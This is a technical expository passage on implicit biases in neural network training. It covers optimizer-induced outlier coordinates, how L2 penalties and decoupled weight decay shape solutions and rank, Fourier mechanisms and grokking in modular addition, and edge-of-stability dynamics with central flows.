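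The architecture by itself does little before training. De Varda and colleagues compared Pythia models that differed only in random seed and data order. The advantage of the original axes grew from 0.003 at the start, which was not statistically significant, to 0.014 by the end of training. The architecture can still have an effect through training, because some of its parts act on each coordinate separately. Feed-forward layers apply a nonlinear function to each of their internal units, which gives those units preferred axes. The residual stream has no such function of its own, but a coordinate that receives most of its input from a few feed-forward units may come to respond as they do. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam could encourage this, since it scales each connecting weight separately. Mamba models showed the same pattern without attention, so attention isn't essential.

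De Varda and colleagues did not vary the optimizer, so their results can't separate Adam's contribution from the architecture's. Doing so would require training models with the same architecture and data, some with Adam and others with scalar-Adam, OrthoAdam or SGD. The experiments on outliers can't replace this comparison. Correlation doesn't depend on a coordinate's scale, so a network without outliers could still have meaningful axes. Elhage and colleagues also note that a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary.

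### Can a network do without its outliers?

A network can learn equally well without outliers, at least at the sizes researchers have tried. Elhage and colleagues found no lasting difference in loss between their rotated models and the original. In the largest GPT-2 model that Kaul and colleagues trained, with 1.4 billion weights, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax lowered the average kurtosis outside the first token from 352 to 3.0, while perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3. These changes reduced training speed by up to a fifth in the smaller models.

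Removing the outliers also made the models easier to compress. Storing numbers in few bits means rounding them to a small set of values. That set has to cover the whole range, so a few huge numbers make the rounding coarser for the rest. When Kaul and colleagues used a basic method to store the 1.4 billion weights of one model in 4 bits each, perplexity rose from 13.4 to 3,578 for the version trained with Adam, but only from 13.3 to 13.6 for the version without the outliers.

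A network that has already grown outliers may depend on them, even if the optimizer caused them. Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier coordinates are an artefact of the optimizer without any meaningful content, because the same coordinates stand out whatever the input. But a large value that is always present raises the overall size by which normalization divides, so deleting it would enlarge every other coordinate, and later layers may have adjusted their weights to it. The collapse under 4-bit storage doesn't show whether the network depends on its outliers, because 4-bit storage disturbs all the other weights as well.

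These experiments don't show whether a trained network depends on its outliers, because none of them removes an outlier after training. Training a new network without outliers shows only that training can find another solution, and rotating a trained network moves the outlier to a new direction without removing it. De Varda and colleagues cite experiments in which switching off selected units disrupted the linguistic features they encode, so trained networks depend on some of their individual coordinates. Testing the outliers would require switching off an outlier coordinate in a network trained with Adam and, separately, replacing it with its average value. If the loss rose only in the first case, the network would depend on the coordinate's average value but not on any information it carries about the input.

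## Can weight decay decide which algorithm a network learns?

In the two-weight model, gradient descent could end anywhere on the line of solutions, depending on where it started. Weight decay removes this dependence by pulling every weight towards zero during training. Developers implement it in two ways. An L2 penalty adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength, so the optimizer receives the gradient $g_t + \lambda w_t$. Decoupled decay leaves the loss and its gradient unchanged, and the update rule shrinks the weights directly by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step.

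For plain gradient descent the two are the same:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(g_t + \lambda w_t) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

In the two-weight model, both versions end at (1, 2) multiplied by $5/(5+\lambda)$, from any starting point. With $\lambda = 0.01$, this point is (0.998, 1.996).

With Adam, an L2 penalty and decoupled weight decay have different effects, because Adam divides the gradient, including the L2 term, by a separate number for each weight. Suppose two weights both equal 1, $\lambda$ is 0.01, and the gradients of the loss keep changing sign, with a size of 1 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second. These gradients cancel on average, leaving only the decay. With an L2 penalty, Adam divides the decay term of 0.01 by about 1 for the first weight and by about 0.014 for the second, so the weights shrink by $0.01\,\eta$ and $0.71\,\eta$ per step. AdamW, which uses decoupled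 decay, shrinks both by $0.01\,\eta$. An L2 penalty under Adam therefore shrinks weights with small gradients the most.

### AdamW and the box

If Adam with an L2 penalty converges, it reaches a stationary point of the loss plus the penalty. It is less obvious what AdamW minimizes, if anything. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if AdamW converges, it reaches a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the loss with no weight exceeding $1/\lambda$ in absolute value. If the loss is convex, that point minimizes the loss within this bound.

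The bound is easiest to see for sign descent with decoupled decay. The gradient moves a weight by $\eta$, and the decay shrinks it by $\eta\lambda|w|$. The two balance at $|w| = 1/\lambda$, so no weight can settle further out. The update can also be written as

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t + \eta\lambda\left(-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\right)$$

The last bracket is the corner of the box of allowed weights that looks best according to the current gradient. Each step moves the weights a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the way to that corner. This is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1950s method for minimizing a function within a bounded region. Xie and Li proved the same result for normalized steepest descent in any norm, with that norm of the weights bounded by $1/\lambda$.

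The theorem for AdamW assumes full-batch gradients, a smooth loss, no $\varepsilon$, step sizes that never increase but have an infinite sum, and $\beta_1 \le \beta_2$. Xie and Li give a counterexample with $\beta_1 > \beta_2$ in which AdamW converges elsewhere. They do not prove that AdamW converges.

Changing only where weight decay enters Adam can change a classifier's predictions. Suppose the earlier training inputs (1, 2) and (4, 4) are both labeled +1, the loss is exponential, and $\lambda = 0.2$. With an L2 penalty, the minimum is at about (0.51, 0.95), close to the direction of the largest Euclidean margin, and the new point (−3, 2) gets a positive score. Inside AdamW's box, the loss is lowest at the corner (5, 5), which has the largest max-norm margin and gives (−3, 2) a negative score.

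In regression, the theorem may do little to narrow down which solution AdamW reaches. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a common setting for language models, it limits each weight to a magnitude of at most 10. In the two-weight model, (1, 2), (5/3, 5/3) and (5, 0) all have zero loss and satisfy this limit, so the theorem allows AdamW to stop at any of them. The limit excludes every exact solution only when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.6.

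### Decay on two factors

When a network multiplies two weight matrices, decay on each of them also affects the rank of the product. Consider a single mode of strength $w = uv$, with both factors positive. The L2 penalty on the factors is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}(u^2+v^2) = \lambda\,uv + \frac{\lambda}{2}(u-v)^2$$

For a given $w$, the weight decay penalty is smallest when the factors are equal, and its value is then $\lambda w$. Summed over all modes, the minimum penalty is $\lambda$ times the nuclear norm of the product.

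The same holds for whole matrices, even if the factors don't start out aligned. For a product $AB^\top$ with singular value decomposition $USV^\top$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|AB^\top\|_* = \mathrm{Tr}(U^\top A\,B^\top V) \;\le\; \|A\|\,\|B\| \;\le\; \tfrac12\left(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2\right)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm and $\|\cdot\|$ the square root of the sum of squared entries. The two ends are equal when $A^\top A = B^\top B$. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, showed that every stationary point of the penalized loss satisfies this condition. With infinitesimal steps, training also approaches it exponentially fast, as long as the weights stay bounded. For a single mode, the loss changes $u^2$ and $v^2$ at the same rate, so only the decay affects their difference, which shrinks like $e^{-2\lambda t}$. The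 penalty therefore acts as a nuclear-norm penalty long before training converges.

A nuclear-norm penalty sets weak modes to exactly zero. With the loss $\tfrac12(\sigma-w)^2$ for each mode, the minimum is at $w = \sigma - \lambda$ if the target $\sigma$ is larger than $\lambda$, and at zero otherwise. For the earlier targets of 4 and 1, a decay of 0.5 gives strengths of 3.5 and 0.5. A decay of 1 gives 3 and 0, so the matrix has rank one. If the network stored the matrix directly instead of as a product, a decay of 1 would give 2 and 0.5, and the rank would stay at two.

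This bias differs from the low-rank bias of gradient descent without decay, and the two can have opposite effects on rank. In Razin and Cohen's four-entry table, gradient descent drove the effective rank towards 1, but a small L2 penalty on the factors puts the minimum at $x = 0$, where the effective rank is 2.

Outside such products, the evidence for low rank is different. As Kobayashi and colleagues describe it, *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022), by Galanti and colleagues, bounds the rank of weight matrices late in training for general architectures, without using the nuclear norm. One way to get such a bound is to use the fact that weight decay shrinks old updates. In a fully connected layer, each training example contributes a gradient of rank one. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01, updates more than about 460 steps old have shrunk by at least 99%,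 so with four examples per batch the matrix is nearly a sum of 1,840 rank-one terms. This limits the rank only if both dimensions of the matrix exceed 1,840. With a step size of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, the window grows to about 150,000 steps, which is too long to give a useful bound for a language model.

Attention multiplies some weight matrices directly, the query matrix with the key matrix and the value matrix with the output matrix. Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay considerably reduced the rank of both products in language models and image transformers, even when no training example was repeated. The lower rank sometimes hurt language modelling, and using a separate decay setting for the attention layers helped. They consider the rank reduction an unintended side effect and see signs of it in the published weights of Llama 2.

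These models mostly train with Adam and decoupled decay. Xie and Li's theorem would allow any exact fit inside the box in this setting, whatever its rank. Gradient noise may explain this mismatch. When noise dominates, Adam's average step is roughly the mean gradient divided by the size of the noise. Setting this equal to the decay $\lambda w$ gives the same balance as an L2 penalty whose strength is $\lambda$ times the size of the noise.

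Weight decay can also change how a language model responds to further training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different decay settings and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. For a model of 1 billion weights trained on 20 tokens per weight, a decay of 0.6 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning. With 140 tokens per weight, the best settings were 0.1 for pretraining loss and 0.3 for fine-tuning. The models that adapted best had slightly higher pretraining losses, so this is not a choice among equally good solutions. We also can't tell from these results whether the models used different algorithms.

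### Addition on a circle

To test whether weight decay affects which algorithm a network learns, researchers need a task whose possible algorithms they can recognize inside the network. The standard choice is modular addition, the same task used for the rotated twins. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. With $p = 7$, 3 + 6 gives 2. Each number has its own input, so the inputs don't indicate that 3 lies between 2 and 4.

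Trained networks commonly solve the task by turning numbers into angles. Place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, 51.4 degrees apart. Then 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 at 308.6 degrees. The sum is 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The network gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

which equals 1 for the right answer and is lower for all others. The frequency $k$ is the number of turns that the $p$ numbers make around the circle. For 3 + 6 with $p = 7$, the scores are:

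| Frequency | $c=2$ | $c=1$ or 3 | $c=0$ or 4 | $c=5$ or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to get the right answer, but the margin over the closest wrong answers is only 0.38. With all three frequencies, the margin is 3.5 because the errors cancel.

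Computing the cosine of a sum of two angles from their sines and cosines requires multiplication, since $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$. A neuron that squares its input can provide such products, because $(\cos x+\cos y)^2$ contains the term $2\cos x\cos y$. Several neurons with the same frequency but shifted angles can then cancel the unwanted terms.

### Why would each neuron use one frequency?

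In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived this mechanism by maximizing the margin. Their network has one hidden layer of squaring neurons and no biases. Each neuron has three lists of weights, $u$ for the first number, $v$ for the second and $w$ for the answers. Given numbers $a$ and $b$, it adds $(u_a+v_b)^2\,w_c$ to the score of answer $c$. With multiple classes, the margin is the smallest gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer, for weights of a fixed size.

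The proof starts with an easier quantity, the average gap over all pairs of inputs and all wrong answers. This average is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons. Each list of weights is a mixture of waves with different frequencies. If the starting angles of these waves fit together as well as possible, a neuron's contribution is proportional to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{p-1} U_k V_k W_k$$

where $U_k$ is the amount of frequency $k$ in $u$, and likewise for $v$ and $w$. The limit on the weights is a limit on the sum of the squares of these amounts.

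Under such a limit, a product of three factors is largest when the neuron uses only one frequency. Suppose the limit allows an amplitude of 1 in each of $u$, $v$ and $w$. With a single frequency, the product is 1. Splitting equally between two frequencies lowers each amplitude to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, so the total is 0.71. With two factors instead of three, splitting would not lower the total, because each product would be 0.5 and $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$.

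To get from the average gap to the smallest one, Morwani and colleagues combined single-frequency neurons into a network in which every pair of inputs has the same gap and all wrong answers tie, as in the bottom row of the table. The smallest gap then equals the average, which no network can exceed. They conclude that every network with the largest margin consists of single-frequency neurons and uses every frequency at least once.

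Other solutions exist, such as a lookup-table network that Morwani and colleagues constructed with two neurons for each pair of inputs. The two neurons' outputs cancel unless both inputs match their pair, in which case they produce the correct answer. This network is also always right, but its weights aren't concentrated at any frequency. For $p = 71$ it needs 10,082 neurons, whereas the Fourier construction needs 280. Its margin, calculated from the formulas, is about a sixth of the largest possible one, even with the best scaling of the weights within its neurons.

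The theorem uses the $L_{2,3}$ norm, whereas ordinary weight decay penalizes the Euclidean norm. The $L_{2,3}$ norm is the cube root of the sum of the cubed Euclidean lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Tripling the output of one of these neurons triples the cube of its length, so splitting a neuron's output among several smaller copies leaves the norm unchanged. The final step of the proof relies on this. Under the Euclidean norm, replacing one neuron with two that each produce half its output raises the sum of squared weights by 26%. Ordinary weight decay therefore favours fewer, larger neurons, and the theorem does not transfer to it directly. Weight decay would still favour the Fourier network over the lookup table, because at equal gaps and $p = 71$ the lookup table's sum of squared weights is at least about eleven times as large.

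The proof also needs at least $4(p-1)$ neurons and a training set that contains all $p^2$ pairs. This leaves no pairs for testing, so the proof concerns the mechanism and not generalization. A 2019 result by Wei and colleagues connects the proof to training. It states that the margin at the global minimum of the loss plus a penalty approaches the largest possible margin as the penalty shrinks to zero. However, gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the global minimum.

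In experiments with $p = 71$, Morwani and colleagues trained 500 squaring neurons with a small $L_{2,3}$ penalty for 40,000 steps. Nearly all the power in each neuron's weights ended up at one frequency, close to the theorem's single-frequency result. They also trained ReLU neurons with an ordinary L2 penalty, which the theorem doesn't cover. These neurons still used the Fourier mechanism, but less exactly, with the strongest frequency typically holding about 90% of the power.

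### Fitting first, generalizing later

When some of the pairs are held out for testing, networks often memorize the training pairs first and learn to add much later. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. According to *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026), they found that weight decay was the most effective way to induce it.

Even the two-weight model shows the effect. Suppose the correct rule is $x_1 + 2x_2$, so the correct output on the new input (1, 0) is 1. Training starts at (20, −10), where the output on the training example is 0. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent reaches the nearest solution, (21, −8), within about ten steps. The output on (1, 0) is then 21, and without decay it would stay there. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the part of the weights that has no effect on the training example shrinks by 0.01% per step, and the test output follows $1 + 20\,e^{-0.0001\,t}$.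 It takes about 30,000 steps to come within 1 of the correct output, while the training error barely changes.

Early in training, the initialization determines which solution the weights reach, because the gradients are large and weight decay has had little effect. Later, the gradients nearly vanish and weight decay becomes the main influence on the weights. Lyu and colleagues made this idea rigorous in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2024).

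Networks trained on modular addition behave similarly. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), a two-layer network learned addition modulo 17 from 158 of the 289 pairs, with an L2 penalty and initial weights five times the usual size. It fitted the training pairs after about 400 steps but took about 10,500 to reach 90% accuracy on the others. At those settings, decay alone would shrink a weight by 63% about every 1,700 steps, so a delay of this length is plausible. The result comes from a single run.

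*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps the outcomes over 7,560 combinations of step size and L2 penalty, for addition modulo 23. Three of its example runs differ mainly in how fast decay works:

| Outcome | Step size | $\lambda$ | Steps in which decay alone shrinks a weight by 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes | 0.87 | 0.000033 | 35,000 |
| Groks | 2.36 | 0.00012 | 3,600 |
| Fits, then forgets | 1.43 | 0.0012 | 560 |

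The run that grokked passed 90% on the held-out pairs at step 8,300. Decay was about ten times slower in the memorizing run, so that run might also have grokked with enough time. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes decay as a threshold that determines whether Fourier structure forms at all. Slow progress can look like a threshold if training stops too early, so a convincing test would require training the runs with weak decay for proportionally longer.

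Researchers have proposed explanations for grokking besides weight decay, including instabilities of adaptive optimizers and a late switch from nearly fixed features to learned ones. Mallinar and colleagues produced grokking in a kernel method that doesn't use backpropagation.

### The same algorithm in more or fewer neurons

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compared many learning rules on addition modulo 31, mostly in networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier algorithm, although the number of neurons that carried it out varied a great deal. If weight decay determined the algorithm, changing how it acts might have produced a different one.

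They counted neurons by the lengths $a_j$ of their outgoing weights:

$$\text{effective number of neurons} = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

This gives 256 if all lengths are equal and 1 if a single neuron has all the weight. The network trained using Adam with an L2 penalty of 0.001 had 154 effective neurons in its first hidden layer. About 84 of the 256 neurons were nearly unused, with outgoing weights shorter than a tenth of the average. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron, the number of effective neurons rose to 254.

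The cause was that an L2 penalty under Adam decays neurons unevenly. When each neuron's decay was scaled in proportion to its gradient, with the gradients unchanged, the computation spread just as widely, over 99% of the layer. It stayed concentrated, in 57% of the layer, when the gradients were equalized but each neuron kept its original ratio of gradient to decay. A neuron drops out of the computation when its gradient is small compared with its decay.

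The weights became concentrated during the delay before generalization. When the networks first fitted the training set, the weights were spread almost evenly, over 99.7% of the layer. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, they were spread over only 59% to 67%. This is consistent with a late phase in which weight decay reshapes a network that already fits its data.

The concentrated network kept a test accuracy above 90% after losing the smallest 62% of its neurons, while the spread-out one managed only 20%. The concentrated network also learned subtraction in 640 epochs instead of 1,540, largely by using previously unused neurons. However, the spread-out network held up better when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random.

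They found the same effect of L2 decay in a language model with 30 million weights. With Adam and an L2 penalty, 24% of the units in its feed-forward layers were nearly unused, compared with 0.9% with AdamW. The number of units a researcher counts in a circuit therefore depends partly on the form of weight decay.

Their comparison also included the optimizer Nero, which grokked without weight decay and reached a test accuracy of 98.5%. But Nero directly constrains the size of each neuron's weights, so they couldn't grow freely even without decay. Four rules, including sign descent and feedback alignment (which sends errors backwards through fixed random weights), fitted the training pairs but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. In these runs, large weights remained in directions that had no effect on the training outputs, like the direction that decay had to clear in the two-weight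 model. The norm of this leftover weight was between 26 and 135, compared with averages of 5.3 to 8.5 for the rules that grokked. However, the norm didn't predict which runs of the same rule would do better.

### Fourier features without decay

Fourier features can also appear without weight decay or a constraint on the weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studied the same type of squaring network as Morwani and colleagues, but with squared loss and very small initial weights. Squared loss has its minimum at finite weights, so training doesn't keep enlarging the margin as it does with the exponential loss. The paper's explanation relies on the order in which neurons grow, much like the explanation of low rank in matrix factorization.

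At the start all neurons are tiny, and the network's error hardly depends on them. Each neuron turns towards the direction in which its output correlates most strongly with the remaining error, and only then does it grow quickly. Once some neurons have grown and removed part of the error, the others align with what is left. Kunin and colleagues call the correlation a neuron's utility. For modular addition, again with the best starting angles, it is proportional to

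$$\sum_{k=1}^{p-1} X_k^3\, U_k V_k W_k$$

where $X_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in the code that represents the numbers. Each term again multiplies three amounts from the neuron's own weights, so the sum is largest for a neuron with a single frequency. The two theories therefore predict the same neurons from nearly the same formula. In one the formula measures a contribution to the final margin, in the other the speed of growth at the start. Finding single-frequency neurons in a trained network doesn't tell us which theory is right.

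The growth theory also predicts that the network learns strong frequencies first. Kunin and colleagues tested this with $p = 20$ and a code made of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them in that order, with a sudden drop in the loss for each. In the usual setup, where every number has its own input, all frequencies are equally strong, so the theory predicts no particular order. The derivation has gaps. It assumes that a whole group of neurons starts growing at once, and Kunin and colleagues only have a proof that their approximation matches gradient descent for a simpler, diagonal linear network. Like Morwani and colleagues, they trained on all pairs, so their result doesn't explain grokking.

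It does show that weight decay isn't necessary for the Fourier mechanism. Decay may still produce it in networks that start with larger weights and memorize first. One test of the two theories would start training from the lookup table, which already solves the task, and add a small L2 penalty. The growth theory gives no reason to expect a change, because there is no error left for neurons to correlate with. If decay selects the algorithm, Fourier neurons should gradually replace the lookup table, unless the table is a stationary point of the penalized loss. Slightly perturbing the weights at random would help rule out that exception. A second test would track each neuron's frequencies in an ordinary grokking run. If neurons settle on one frequency before the network fits its training data, that would support the growth theory. Settling only during the long delay afterward would support selection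 by decay.

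## What do step size and gradient noise select?

In the two-weight model, gradient descent reached the same solution with every step size small enough to converge. All the solutions of that model have the same curvature, so they all allow the same step sizes. In networks with several layers, solutions differ in curvature, and gradient descent can settle only at solutions whose curvature is low enough for its step size.

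### A limit on curvature

Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly $\tfrac12 Sx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum and $S$ is the curvature. The slope is $Sx$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta S)\,x_t$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $S = 15$, the factor is −0.5. Each step lands on the other side of the minimum at half the distance, so training converges. With $S = 25$, the factor is −1.5, and the weights move away from the minimum no matter how close they start. The threshold is $S = 2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

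With many weights, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Gradient descent follows the equation above separately along each eigenvector. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and gradient descent moves away from a minimum whose sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. In the two-weight model, the sharpness is 5 everywhere on the line of solutions, so gradient descent converges for step sizes below $2/5 = 0.4$ and diverges above that.

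Now suppose a network multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$, and should output 1 for the input 1. The loss is $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. Every point with $uv = 1$ computes the same function, but the Hessian there has the eigenvalues 0 and $u^2+v^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the solution (1, 1) has a sharpness of 2 and is stable. The solution (5, 0.2) has a sharpness of 25.04 and is not. Gradient descent that starts right next to it behaves like this:

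| Step | $u$ | $v$ | $uv$ | $u^2+v^2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.21 | 1.05 | 25.0 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 25.1 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 4.98 | 0.46 | 2.28 | 25.0 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 4.49 | 1.13 | 5.09 | 21.5 | 8.4 |
| 16 | 3.58 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 12.9 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 3.57 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 12.8 | 0.000001 |

The loss rises by a factor of several thousand before training settles at a flatter solution. With a step size of 0.01, the limit would be 200, and training would stop at about (5.00, 0.20). Both solutions compute the same function with different weights, and the step size determines which one training reaches.

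In matrix factorization with infinitesimal steps, $u^2-v^2$ never changed. A finite step multiplies it by $1-\eta^2(uv-1)^2$. This factor is almost 1 while the error is small, but the large oscillations around step 12 cut $u^2-v^2$ by up to 17% per step. This brought the sharpness well below the limit of 20, so the limit alone doesn't determine the final sharpness.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, proved that this outcome holds generally for the model, including when $u$ and $v$ are vectors. From almost every start, gradient descent converges to a solution with $u^2+v^2 \le 2/\eta$ if $\eta$ is at most 1/3 and at most $4/(u_0^2+v_0^2+4)$, where $u_0$ and $v_0$ are the initial weights. For the start in the table, the second bound is 0.138. In one experiment, the two vectors had ten entries each and initial lengths of 18 and 0.09. With the largest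 step size the theorem allows, the distance between them fell from 18 to 0.015.

Step size affects which zero-gradient points training can approach. These points are the fixed points of gradient descent, and *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that they are the same for every step size.

### Networks train at the limit

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that ordinary training reaches the stability limit even when it starts far below it, although a developer could avoid instability by taking very small steps. When they trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness kept rising, apart from brief dips, as long as it was below $2/\eta$. They called this progressive sharpening. In one image classifier trained with nearly infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose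 from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

With larger steps, the sharpness rises only until it reaches $2/\eta$. The weights then start to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic, and the loss spikes. But training doesn't diverge. The sharpness hovers at or just above $2/\eta$ for the rest of training, while the loss fluctuates from step to step but falls in the long run. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

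To check that the step size was limiting the sharpness, they trained a network with $\eta = 2/200$ until its sharpness levelled off at 200, and then cut the step size to $2/300$. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300. A solution selected by large steps can therefore be lost if the step size shrinks later, as it does in many training schedules.

Momentum raises the limit to $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, which is $3.8/\eta$ for $\beta = 0.9$, and the sharpness levelled off there too. Progressive sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness typically dropped at the end of training.

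Nobody has a general explanation for progressive sharpening. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) concludes that it happens only when the sharpness starts below the level where it would settle, but this condition doesn't explain what causes it.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Oscillations on a quadratic would grow forever, so something beyond the quadratic approximation must stop them. A small example shows what it is. Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, illustrate their analysis with a loss of the form

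$$L = (1+z^2)\,x^2$$

This is a valley with zero loss everywhere on its floor, $x = 0$. The walls are steeper where $|z|$ is larger, and the sharpness on the floor is $2(1+z^2)$. The slope along the valley, $2zx^2$, is zero on the floor but pushes $z$ towards zero on both walls, because $x^2$ is positive on both. Oscillating from wall to wall therefore moves the weights towards the flatter part of the valley.

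With $\eta = 0.1$, the sharpness reaches the limit of 20 at $z = 3$. Suppose training starts at $z = 3.2$ with a tiny $x$. At first, $x$ changes sign at each step and its magnitude grows by about a quarter. As it grows, $z$ starts to fall. Once $z$ is below 3, the oscillation dies out, and training stops at about $z = 2.8$, where the sharpness is just under 18.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the same effect occurs in general. Suppose the weights oscillate around a point $\bar w$ along the sharpest direction $q$, at a distance $x$. The gradient at the displaced point is

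$$\nabla L(\bar w + xq) = \nabla L(\bar w) + x\,S\,q + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S + \dots$$

The middle term drives the oscillation and cancels on average, because $x$ alternates in sign. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss and doesn't cancel. It contains $\nabla S$, the gradient of the sharpness, so gradient descent on the loss also performs some gradient descent on the sharpness. This effect gets stronger as the oscillation grows.

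Together with progressive sharpening, this produces a feedback loop. Let $y$ be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, and let $\alpha = -\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$ measure how fast descending the loss raises the sharpness. Damian and colleagues approximate the dynamics by

$$x_{t+1} = -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac12\|\nabla S\|^2 x_t^2\right)$$

While $x$ is small, $y$ rises steadily. When $y$ becomes positive, $x$ grows until the squared term outweighs $\alpha$ and pushes $y$ below zero. Then $x$ shrinks and the cycle repeats. Ecologists use equations of the same form to model predator and prey populations.

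Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent stays close to the path of an algorithm that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$, so self-stabilization caps the sharpness but does not minimize it. The proof assumes progressive sharpening along that path and only one eigenvalue near the limit.

Arora and colleagues proved that two variants of gradient descent have a stronger bias towards low sharpness. In one, every step has the same length, and the other trains on the square root of the loss. Their steps don't shrink near a minimum, so they keep crossing the valley floor and drifting along it towards lower sharpness. The theorem describes the limit of very small steps and requires occasional tiny random perturbations, although the experiments worked without them.

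### Predicting the averaged path

The exact oscillations are hard to predict, especially when several eigenvalues have reached the limit and their oscillations interact. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, predict the average path instead. In the expansion of the gradient, they replace $x$ by its average of zero and $x^2$ by its average $\sigma^2$. This gives the central flow,

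$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right]$$

The size of the oscillations doesn't need to be measured. The sharpness stays at $2/\eta$ only if its two influences cancel, which requires

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,(-\nabla L\cdot\nabla S)}{\|\nabla S\|^2}$$

Geometrically, the flow removes from the loss gradient the part that would raise the sharpness and follows what remains. Below the limit, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the flow is ordinary gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. When several eigenvalues are at the limit, a matrix takes the place of $\sigma^2$. The step size has two separate roles in this description. It sets the speed, and it sets the region of weights in which training can move. (Whether a solution favoured by such a modified problem counts as an adaptation is a separate question.)

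One test compared the central flow with the actual training of an image transformer on part of CIFAR-10, with a step size of 0.01. The transformer's sharpness reached the limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps, and a second eigenvalue reached it after about 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights throughout, whereas ordinary gradient flow, which ignores the limit, moved further and further away. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the average squared size of the oscillations in each sharp direction. Similar tests succeeded on several other architectures.

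This is much stronger evidence than agreement on a toy model, because the prediction covers the weights themselves over thousands of steps. Still, the derivation is informal, and the tests used full-batch training. The predictions became less accurate at large step sizes and after large loss spikes, and small errors sometimes accumulated, mainly with cross-entropy loss.

Work from 2026 has made the derivation more rigorous and extended it to other optimizers. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the flow for a minimal example by separating the step-by-step sign changes, the slower cycles of self-stabilization and the even slower drift of the average. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) tracks the midpoint between consecutive steps and the distance between them, which keeps the cycles visible.

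A third approach, in *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), starts from a function of two successive points $w$ and $w'$:

$$L(w) + L(w') - \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\|w-w'\|^2$$

The edge coupling's gradient is zero exactly where gradient descent either stands still or alternates forever between two points. In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), Regis and Chewi derived both flows from this function and argued that the central flow is a time average of rod flow. In a small network with two sharp directions, the distance between rod flow's description of the oscillations and the central flow's was 0.69 for a single step and 0.06 for an average over 250 steps, where 0 means identical.

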